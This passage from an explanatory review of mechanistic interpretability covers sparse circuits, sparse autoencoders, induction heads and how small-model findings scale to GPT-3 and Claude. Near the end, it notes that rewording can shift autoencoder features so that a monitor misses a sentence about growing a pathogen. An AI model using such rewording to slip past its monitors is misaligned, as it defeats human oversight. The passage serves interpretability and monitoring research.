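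They then picked a node in the sparse model that recorded the kind of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both cases were hand-picked, and the group calls them preliminary. They show that the dense model has a direction with the expected effect on its output, but not that it computes the answer with the same circuit as the sparse model.

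### Do the circuits match what the model does?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeats the sparse-model experiment on short English tasks, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name. It reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full model reaches its answers.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that after a woman's name, one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "she", a second subtracts 3, and a third adds 2. In the full model, the first two cancel, so the third determines the answer. Freezing the second and third leaves the first, which solves the task alone, so the search could accept it as the circuit. Freezing only the first leaves a total of −1, which makes the answer wrong. The first neuron therefore passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, even though the second cancels its effect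 in the full model.

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values from other, randomly chosen texts instead of freezing them at an average. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to satisfy. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses weight-sparse training to study this kind of problem, because smaller circuits are easier to extract repeatedly and compare.

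Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one nonzero weight at a time to find when it matters across the whole range of training text, without using tasks. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write short computer programs to pick out such tokens. To test a program, they restore the weight only at the tokens it picks out. This must undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else must undo no more than 25%. The program must also pick out no more than half of all tokens.

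The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that passed. The middle two models share an architecture, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary language model.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

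At first, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to have an explanation, but the fall from left to right shows why explanations need to be checked on new text. On the strictest measure, the sparse model of stories scores about six times as high as its dense counterpart. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no short description that holds up. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

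### Sparse activations and sparse connections

Bricken and colleagues judged the architectural route unworkable, and two years later Gao and colleagues reported success with it. The findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits for particular tasks and don't claim to have a fully monosemantic model. They acknowledge that many concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work.

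The two approaches also limit different resources, which changes the one-neuron example. Suppose that each feature arrives through one entry of the residual stream and each next token depends on one other entry. A single neuron that is on for both A and B needs two incoming connections and two outgoing ones. Separate neurons for A and B also need four connections in total, but they let the model tell A from B, which lowers its loss from 0.69 to (1/2) ln 2, or about 0.35. If connections are limited and the number of neurons is not, training should lead to the readable arrangement. Real features need more connections, and some could share them, so the advantage won't always be so clear.

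Gao and colleagues similarly found that with sparse weights, their models could have more neurons active at once before the neurons became polysemantic. A moderate limit on activations helped further, but a severe one worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. They don't know whether the remaining polysemantic nodes would disappear in much wider models, or whether a little superposition is always worth having.

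Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of language models give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they use neurons to trace circuits directly. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. If it included the neuron that responds to Korean, citations, dialogue and HTTP requests, a reader would have to work out which of the four it was responding to.

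## How far is a one-layer model from GPT-3 in numbers?

GPT-3 has the same kinds of parts as the 512-neuron model: an embedding, attention heads, MLP layers and an unembedding. The two differ mostly in how many of these parts they have and the order the parts work in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3's dimensions, and Bricken and colleagues give those of the small model. The entries marked "about" are estimates from these dimensions.

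| | 512-neuron model | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 12,288 | 96 |
| Neurons | 512 | 4,718,592 | 9,216 |
| Weights inside the layers | about 197,000 | about 174 billion | 885,000 |
| All parameters | about 13 million | 175 billion | 13,000 |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion | 3 |
| Training operations | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80,000 |

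Each of GPT-3's 96 MLP layers has 49,152 neurons, four times the number of entries in the residual stream. The total is 4,718,592 neurons, or 9,216 times 512. GPT-3 also has 96 attention heads in each layer, 9,216 in all. The one-layer attention-only model in which Elhage and colleagues counted copying heads had 12.

GPT-3's weight count can be estimated from the width of its residual stream, which is 12,288. In each layer, the attention heads together use four matrices of 12,288² weights, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and the MLP's two matrices hold as many weights as eight more. That makes 12 × 12,288², or 1.81 billion, weights per layer and 173.9 billion in all 96 layers. An embedding table for about 50,000 tokens adds 0.6 billion, which brings the total very close to the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues report in their appendix.

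The same rule gives the 512-neuron model about 197,000 weights in its single layer. If its vocabulary also has about 50,000 entries, the embedding and unembedding matrices add 12.8 million, or about 98% of its parameters. In GPT-3, these matrices account for less than 1%. Comparing total parameters therefore understates the gap. In the layers, where the model combines information from different tokens, GPT-3 has about 885,000 (96 × 96 × 96) times as many weights, because it has 96 times as many layers and each matrix has 96 times as many rows and columns.

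Brown and colleagues estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. A prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes about four more. For GPT-3, 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The small model's figure leaves out the embedding, since looking up a row in a table needs no multiplication. A computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would train the small model in about an hour and GPT-3 in about ten years.

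Training text is the only row where the models are close, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and the small model on nearly 8,000. If long training leads a model to store its features more cleanly, as Bricken and colleagues hypothesized, GPT-3's features could be messier than the small model's for a reason other than size.

### Width and depth

A wider one-layer model has more parts, but a researcher could still study them one at a time in the same way. The path expansion writes the logits as a sum over routes from the input tokens to the output. If all 9,216 of GPT-3's heads were in a single layer with no MLP, this sum would have 9,217 terms, one for each head and one for the direct path, compared with 13 for a layer with 12 heads.

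Depth multiplies the routes. At each layer, a route can go through any one of the heads or bypass them all, so *L* layers with *H* heads each give

(*H* + 1)ᴸ

paths, if the attention patterns are held fixed and the MLP layers ignored. Two layers of 12 heads give 13², or 169. GPT-3's arrangement gives 97⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰.

Most of these paths may not matter, since nearly all of them pass through more than 90 heads, and even paths through two heads contributed little in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. But the count doesn't show which paths do matter, and 42 million of them pass through exactly two heads. The two heads in any of those 42 million paths could also compose through queries or keys. The count leaves out that kind of composition, as well as the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of GPT-3's weights.

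So a one-layer model differs from GPT-3 in more than scale. Even if it were widened to 4.7 million neurons, it would have no attention head that uses another head's output.

### How large would the dictionary be?

The largest dictionary for the 512-neuron model had 256 features per neuron. At that ratio, GPT-3's 4,718,592 neurons would need about 1.2 billion features. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had eight features per neuron. At that ratio, GPT-3 would need about 38 million.

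These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the right ratio. Bricken and colleagues ask whether it stays constant as models grow, but leave the question open. The ratio is unsettled even for their own model, where wider dictionaries produced both new features and many useless entries.

The autoencoder's size is easier to work out. It needs one weight from every neuron to every feature and another one back, so its weight count is

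2 × neurons × features

For a layer of 10,000 neurons with 100 features per neuron, this is 2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000, or 20 billion weights, which is the group's estimate. Doubling the width of the layer quadruples the total, because it doubles the number of both neurons and features. At 100 features per neuron, one GPT-3 layer, with 49,152 neurons, would need about 480 billion weights, nearly three times as many as all of GPT-3.

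| Features per neuron | Features for all of GPT-3 | Autoencoder weights for all of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 million | 3.7 trillion |
| 100 | 472 million | 46 trillion |
| 256 | 1.2 billion | 119 trillion |

With eight features per neuron, an autoencoder has 32 times as many weights as the MLP layer it describes, in both GPT-3 and the 512-neuron model. The small model's layer has so few weights that training its autoencoder still took little computation. Training such an autoencoder for each of GPT-3's 96 layers, on 8 billion activation vectors per layer as in the original experiment, would take more than half as many operations as training GPT-3. With 100 features per neuron, it would take about seven times as many as GPT-3's training. Bricken and colleagues warn that training the autoencoder could take more computation than training the model, partly because finding rare features may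 require a substantial fraction of the model's training text.

Someone would then have to interpret the features. At one minute each, about the fastest pace Elhage and colleagues reached when they compared activation functions, one person would need about eight and a half hours for the one-layer model's 512 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would take that person about 39 years, and 1.2 billion features would take 10,000 years.

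A language model can write the descriptions instead, but checking them also gets expensive. At the rate Bricken and colleagues estimated for 100,000 features, predicting 1.2 billion features from their descriptions would cost $150 million to $300 million for a single text. The price of running language models has changed since that estimate, but checking 1.2 billion features would still cost 12,000 times as much as checking 100,000. The group also doubts that relying on AI to understand AI would be fully satisfying. It lists analyzing so many features as a separate barrier, which would remain even if sparse autoencoders completely solved superposition.

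### Arithmetic in eight sizes of model

The difference in ability is harder to quantify, because a one-layer language model scores close to zero on most of the tests designed for GPT-3. The closest substitute for a direct comparison is the series of eight models of different sizes that Brown and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters.

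"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested the GPT-3 models mainly by few-shot learning. The prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. For arithmetic, the problems were questions in ordinary English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only an exactly correct answer counted.

GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and scored below 10% on every other kind of arithmetic. A search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of 2,000 three-digit subtractions, so GPT-3 can't have memorised many of the answers. Its mistakes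 often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating.

Average loss falls steadily instead of jumping. Brown and colleagues plotted it against training compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones. The smallest had about 100,000 parameters, excluding embeddings, roughly half as many as the 512-neuron model has in its layer. With both axes logarithmic, loss falls along a nearly straight line across this range. Someone with only the small models could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well, but would have had no reason to expect it to do three-digit addition.

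Part of the jump may come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets 73%. A steady improvement in per-digit accuracy would look sudden in the published scores. Depth and width also grew together, from 40 layers to 96 and from about 5,100 entries to 12,288, so we can't tell from the results which of them mattered.

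Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. One test asks for the last word of a passage, which requires reading the whole passage. Adding fill-in-the-blank examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, but lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 12 layers, by almost 20%.

One layer can be enough for addition. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113, and it gets almost every sum right. GPT-3, by contrast, learned addition while being trained to predict web pages and books, and a few lines of text are enough to prompt it to add.

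### Stories from a single layer

How well a one-layer model writes depends heavily on what it writes about. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, suspected that small models write badly because ordinary training text covers too many subjects, and that learning English itself might take much less capacity. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, they required each one to include a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 words.

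Models trained on these stories, including some with a single layer, produce several paragraphs of fluent and mostly coherent text. Given a story in which a dog destroys a snowman, a one-layer model with 21 million parameters generated an ending where the children cry, their mother comes out to comfort them, and everyone goes inside for hot chocolate. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters but was trained on general web text, continued the same story with a snowman covered in real hair and a boy who had saved the world.

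GPT-4 graded the models' completions out of 10. The grammar and consistency scores are based on ten completions for each of about 50 handwritten story openings. For the last column, models trained on a second version of the dataset had to write a story that followed instructions, such as including certain words or matching a summary.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
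| 1 layer, width 1,024 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers, width 1,024 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 12 layers, width 1,024 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 layers, width 512 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 12 layers, width 64 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 6.4 | 6.0 | not tested |

Adding a second layer raises the score for following instructions by nearly two points, while ten more layers add almost nothing. Extra parameters don't explain the gain from the second layer. Each layer has about twelve times the width squared in weights, so the two-layer model of width 512 has half as many weights in its layers as the one-layer model of width 1,024. Yet it scores 1.7 points higher on instructions and about the same on grammar. This fits the theory that a second layer helps because its heads can use the output of heads in the first. But Eldan and Li did not look for induction heads in these models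 or remove any, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether such heads cause the improvement.

Depth isn't enough either, as the 12-layer model of width 64 shows. On a set of short prompts, the one-layer model got some everyday facts right, for example that a tired girl goes to bed, but failed every test of keeping track of context. In one test, a girl introduces herself to Alice and Jack as Jane and asks for their names, and the one-layer model had Jack reply that he was Jane. An eight-layer model of width 64 got no facts right but passed several of the context tests. Eldan and Li conclude that knowledge depends more on width and context-tracking more on depth.

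The grades call for some caution because GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the imitations, and the GPT-2 models had never been trained on stories of this kind. A grammar score of 7.8 means that a model writes good sentences in stories about things like snowmen, dogs and hot chocolate. The 512-neuron model has an eighth of the width and was trained on much broader data, including Arabic, DNA sequences and HTML, so there is no reason to expect similar prose from it. Still, these results make a one-layer model a less trivial object of study than the text it produces after training on broad data would suggest.

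### GPT-3 beside current models

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is no longer especially large. In 2026, the French company Mistral AI released a model six times its size, with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) had given 49 billion active parameters for the preview version. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion were active (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Mistral publishes the weights of these models, so anyone who downloads them can check the totals. When a model is available only as an online service, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses.

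The two numbers differ because these models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's groups of weights. Mistral Large 4 therefore applies fewer than a third as many weights to each token as GPT-3 does, although the whole model is much larger. The context window has grown far more than either number, from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to a million.

To interpret a mixture of experts, a researcher has to explain why the model sent a token to a particular group of neurons before asking what that group does with it. Neither GPT-3 nor the 512-neuron model requires this extra step. Mistral Large 4's separate image-processing component has 1.6 billion parameters, about 120 times the estimate for the entire 512-neuron model.

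## Which findings from small models hold in large ones?

A mechanism found in a small model may or may not exist in a large one. Researchers have looked for three: induction heads, the features that sparse autoencoders extract, and the circular method of adding numbers. There is good evidence that large models contain all three. There is much less evidence that they contribute as much to the model's behavior as they do in small models, and for induction heads some evidence suggests they don't.

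### Induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters

Besides their small transformers, Olsson and colleagues followed six "full-scale" models through training. The smallest had 4 layers and 13 million parameters, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as GPT-3. All six formed induction heads early in training. In each, the gap between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 widened at about the same time and by about the same amount as in a two-layer model.

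The researchers graded their own evidence by the kind of model it came from:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades fall from left to right mainly because the group had no ablations for the full-scale models. It also had at most 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one. Around the time of the change, neighbouring snapshots of the large models are at least 2 billion tokens apart, so two events that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

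Evidence from timing is weaker in large models for another reason. They have more heads, so they can form combinations of heads that a small model can't. If these form during the same period of training as the hypothesized combination, they could account for most of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis.

The improvement stays near 0.4 nats in models from two layers to 40, but large models may need mechanisms beyond those in small models to achieve it. Large models predict better from the start and gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. Lowering the loss by another 0.4 nats from there is probably harder.

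The group's other evidence from large models comes from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. These heads meet the strict definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens, but they also match text less literally. One helps with translation. When an English sentence is followed by its French and German versions, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning comes next, even where the languages order their words differently.

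Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly across lines of all four kinds. It often skipped lines of a different kind even when they shared a word with the current one. This is good evidence that induction heads in a large model can match on meaning as well as on tokens, but a few selected heads can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

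Later ablations support a causal role for induction heads in models larger than those Olsson and colleagues ablated. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they could predict only by learning from the context. Removing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance, so something else in it could do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

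Copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined, and removing the strongest one impaired copying. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. In a model of 70 million parameters, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. These results show that an account based only on attention would be incomplete, but not that MLPs matter more for copying, because an entire MLP layer is a much larger part of a model than one head.

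### Few-shot learning relies on other heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls over a long text. This differs from the few-shot learning that GPT-3 became known for. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured both in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the two depend on different attention heads.

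In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right continuation is "Cairo", which an induction head can't copy because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Earlier researchers had identified heads whose output seems to represent the task itself, here "name the capital", and called them function-vector heads. To find such heads, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the saved average. If the probability of "Cairo" rises, the head's output must carry information about the task.

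Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head ranks at about the 90th to 95th percentile as an induction head, and vice versa. Removing the best induction heads will therefore remove some that also represent tasks, so researchers may attribute to induction effects that come from task representation.

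To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers removed each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Someone who had studied only that model would have wrongly expected induction heads to matter for few-shot learning in the larger ones.

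The selection method favours function-vector heads to some extent, because it picks them for their effect on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to test the ablations.

The result reverses when the measure is the loss over a long text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. The original finding therefore holds for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning.

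*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between function-vector heads and induction heads, both in models that gain layers during training and in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks. In ordinary prediction, the effect of removing induction heads grows with position in the text and eventually exceeds the effect of removing function-vector heads.

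### Training a model not to copy

Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that a model first learns to copy and then builds more abstract abilities on that. If so, a model could need induction heads to develop few-shot learning, even though it no longer depends on them once trained.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training loss of a one-billion-parameter model. When a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, the loss ignored the second token of the repeated pair, so the model gained nothing by predicting it with an induction head. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. Looking up an earlier pair could have predicted almost a third of the text, which helps to explain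 why the formation of induction heads is visible in the average loss.

By the end of training, the model trained not to copy was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained model. Training on less text did not cause this gap. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model trained not to copy.

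The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a capital or translating a word. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples. The second row of the table leaves out prompts where it does.

| Average accuracy (%) | Trained normally | Trained not to copy |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Right answer absent from the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

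Part of the normal model's score evidently came from copying. The model trained not to copy did better when copying couldn't help. The two models acquired the ability at similar points in training, but the one trained not to copy did not go through the abrupt change that usually accompanies the formation of induction heads.

This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the abrupt change. The altered model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn this way without any. The main results also come from a single training run of each kind, and with accuracies near 20%, it is unclear how much copying would contribute in a more capable model. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

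Results from small models reliably predicted that larger models would have induction heads and that these would help them use repetition, but they were a poor guide to what makes few-shot prompting work. The largest model in these ablations has 7 billion parameters, so applying either conclusion to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, is an extrapolation.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

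When Bricken and colleagues published their work on the 512-neuron model, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model in practical use. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic has not published the model's size.

The autoencoder reconstructed the residual stream halfway through the network instead of the activations of MLP neurons. The stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The group also hoped to avoid problems with features that the model spreads over several layers. But the stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so a feature found there shows what information is present, not which layer computed it.

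The group trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

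Many of these features are more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to sarcasm or to errors in code. No formula identifies sarcasm as one could identify Arabic script. For four features with straightforward meanings, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Examples that activated a feature strongly fitted its description very well, but those that activated it weakly fitted less closely and, for the bridge feature, included other bridges and tourist attractions.

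Many layers come after the middle of Claude, so the researchers could not read a feature's effect on the logits from the weights, as is possible in a one-layer model. Instead, they set a feature to a chosen value and observed what the model wrote. They report that the changes generally fitted the features' descriptions. This causal test is convincing for the features they tried, but each feature and each kind of text needs its own test.

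The same caution applies to features that seem important for safety, such as those for deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. A feature that responds to stories about liars would help any language model predict text.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstructions of Claude's residual stream left up to 35% of its variance unexplained. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the features capture what the model computes.

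The effect of such omissions is easier to see in GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the model's residual stream, five sixths of the way through its layers. A Top-k autoencoder and other changes kept the share of dead features down to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

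By Bricken and colleagues' measure, the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss. The two figures describe the same reconstruction but give very different impressions of its quality. That measure's zero baseline inflates the score even more here than in the one-layer model, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have written, whereas zeroing the MLP layer left the direct path and the attention heads intact.

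A tenth of GPT-3's compute would be enough to train a model of roughly 17 billion parameters on the same amount of text. That is close to the size of the 13-billion-parameter model that did much worse than GPT-3 at arithmetic. An explanation that accounts only for the performance of a model that size could miss many of the abilities that make GPT-3 interesting.

Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The best-fitting curves included some error that no increase in dictionary size would remove. This error could be noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

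People also can't interpret everything the dictionary does capture. Gao and colleagues say that a large fraction of randomly chosen feature activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet represent a single thing. They also warn that a description that is too broad can still get a high automated score if the test gives little weight to false alarms. For example, one feature responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" can score well on such a test.

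Bricken and colleagues had found one test too compute-intensive, which was to predict activations from descriptions and feed them back into the model. Gao and colleagues ran a version that takes less compute on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using short token patterns with gaps instead of English descriptions. With the predicted activations, the model still performed better than a predictor that uses only which token tends to follow which. That is a modest standard, since a model with no layers can store those statistics. But unlike the 79% for the one-layer model, the test combines coverage and interpretability in one number.

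### Do the features belong to the model?

The shuffled-weights control and the work of Heap and colleagues showed that features from networks with shuffled or random weights can also get good automated scores, so the scores by themselves don't show that a trained model's features are meaningful. The interventions on Claude are evidence that they are, because turning up a feature in a random network would not make it start writing about the Golden Gate Bridge.

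Another problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them appeared in both. If each dictionary listed the model's real features, the overlap should be much larger. The results fit better with the view that a dictionary is one of several workable ways to divide up the same activations, as feature splitting in the one-layer model had already suggested.

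Sparse autoencoder features have also disappointed in a practical use, detecting properties of a text from a model's internal activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on these features with classifiers trained directly on the activations. The feature-based classifiers sometimes did better but had no consistent advantage, even when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. This is a serious objection to using autoencoders to monitor for known properties, but a weaker objection to using them to discover features that nobody thought to look for, such as the third base64 feature in the one-layer model.

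The newest criticism is that small changes to the input can change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They did this for autoencoders and for transcoders, which reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing a single word reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list.

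The next table converts some of their figures in this way. The last column is for a language model's rewording of the whole sentence.

| Model and method | Shared features, one word replaced | Shared features, sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
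| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 11 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The overlap of 0.27 for GPT-2's autoencoder is an extreme case, because it was the lowest of the nine combinations tested. The figures are also for the worst layer, and the replacements were chosen as attacks.

Some of the instability in the descriptions comes from the models themselves. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change a sentence's meaning, because dictionaries list synonyms without regard to context. The models may also respond differently to two sentences that mean the same thing. Replacing one word changed the underlying model's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful description of its activations should change in those cases too. The activations may also change when the top prediction stays the same.

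The method still makes a difference. GPT-2's transcoder kept nearly twice as many features as its autoencoder, but Gemma's results go the other way, so neither method is generally more stable. For someone who wants to monitor a model, the cause of the instability may matter less than its effect. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a change of wording they concerned workplace culture. A monitor that relied on those features would have missed the reworded sentence.

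Large models contain interpretable features that affect what they write. There is no comparable evidence that a dictionary gives the one correct list of a large model's features, or that the list accounts for nearly everything the model does.

### Addition in larger models

Addition allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can look in larger models for the specific algorithm found in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three language models of 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the one-layer model, these had learned addition as a by-product of predicting ordinary text.

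They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on several circles and partly by a value that grows steadily with its size. They call this representation a helix, the shape of a line that goes around a circle while it rises. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so adding 10 to a number brings it back to the same point on the third circle.

To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, start with 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers whose last digit is 5. On the circle of period 100, the two angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. That circle alone would identify 95, but only by a small margin, since 95 scores 1 and both 94 and 96 score 0.998. On the circle of period 10, those two neighbours score only 0.81. The model can use the large circle for the approximate answer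 and the small ones to determine the last digit.

The method resembles the Clock algorithm that the one-layer model uses for addition modulo 113, but the frequencies differ. Its periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit the decimal system, while the one-layer model's five frequencies have no special connection with how people write numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by replacing a model's activations with values computed from the helix, which largely preserved its ability to add. They could also use the helix to describe much of what the important attention heads and MLP layers output. They could not isolate the exact step by which the MLP layers turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. Researchers have a precise account of this step in the one-layer model, down to the products of cosines and sines. There is therefore good evidence for the helix representation,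 but weaker evidence for the algorithm that uses it.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. It used circuit tracing, a method that tries to follow a single answer through all the layers.

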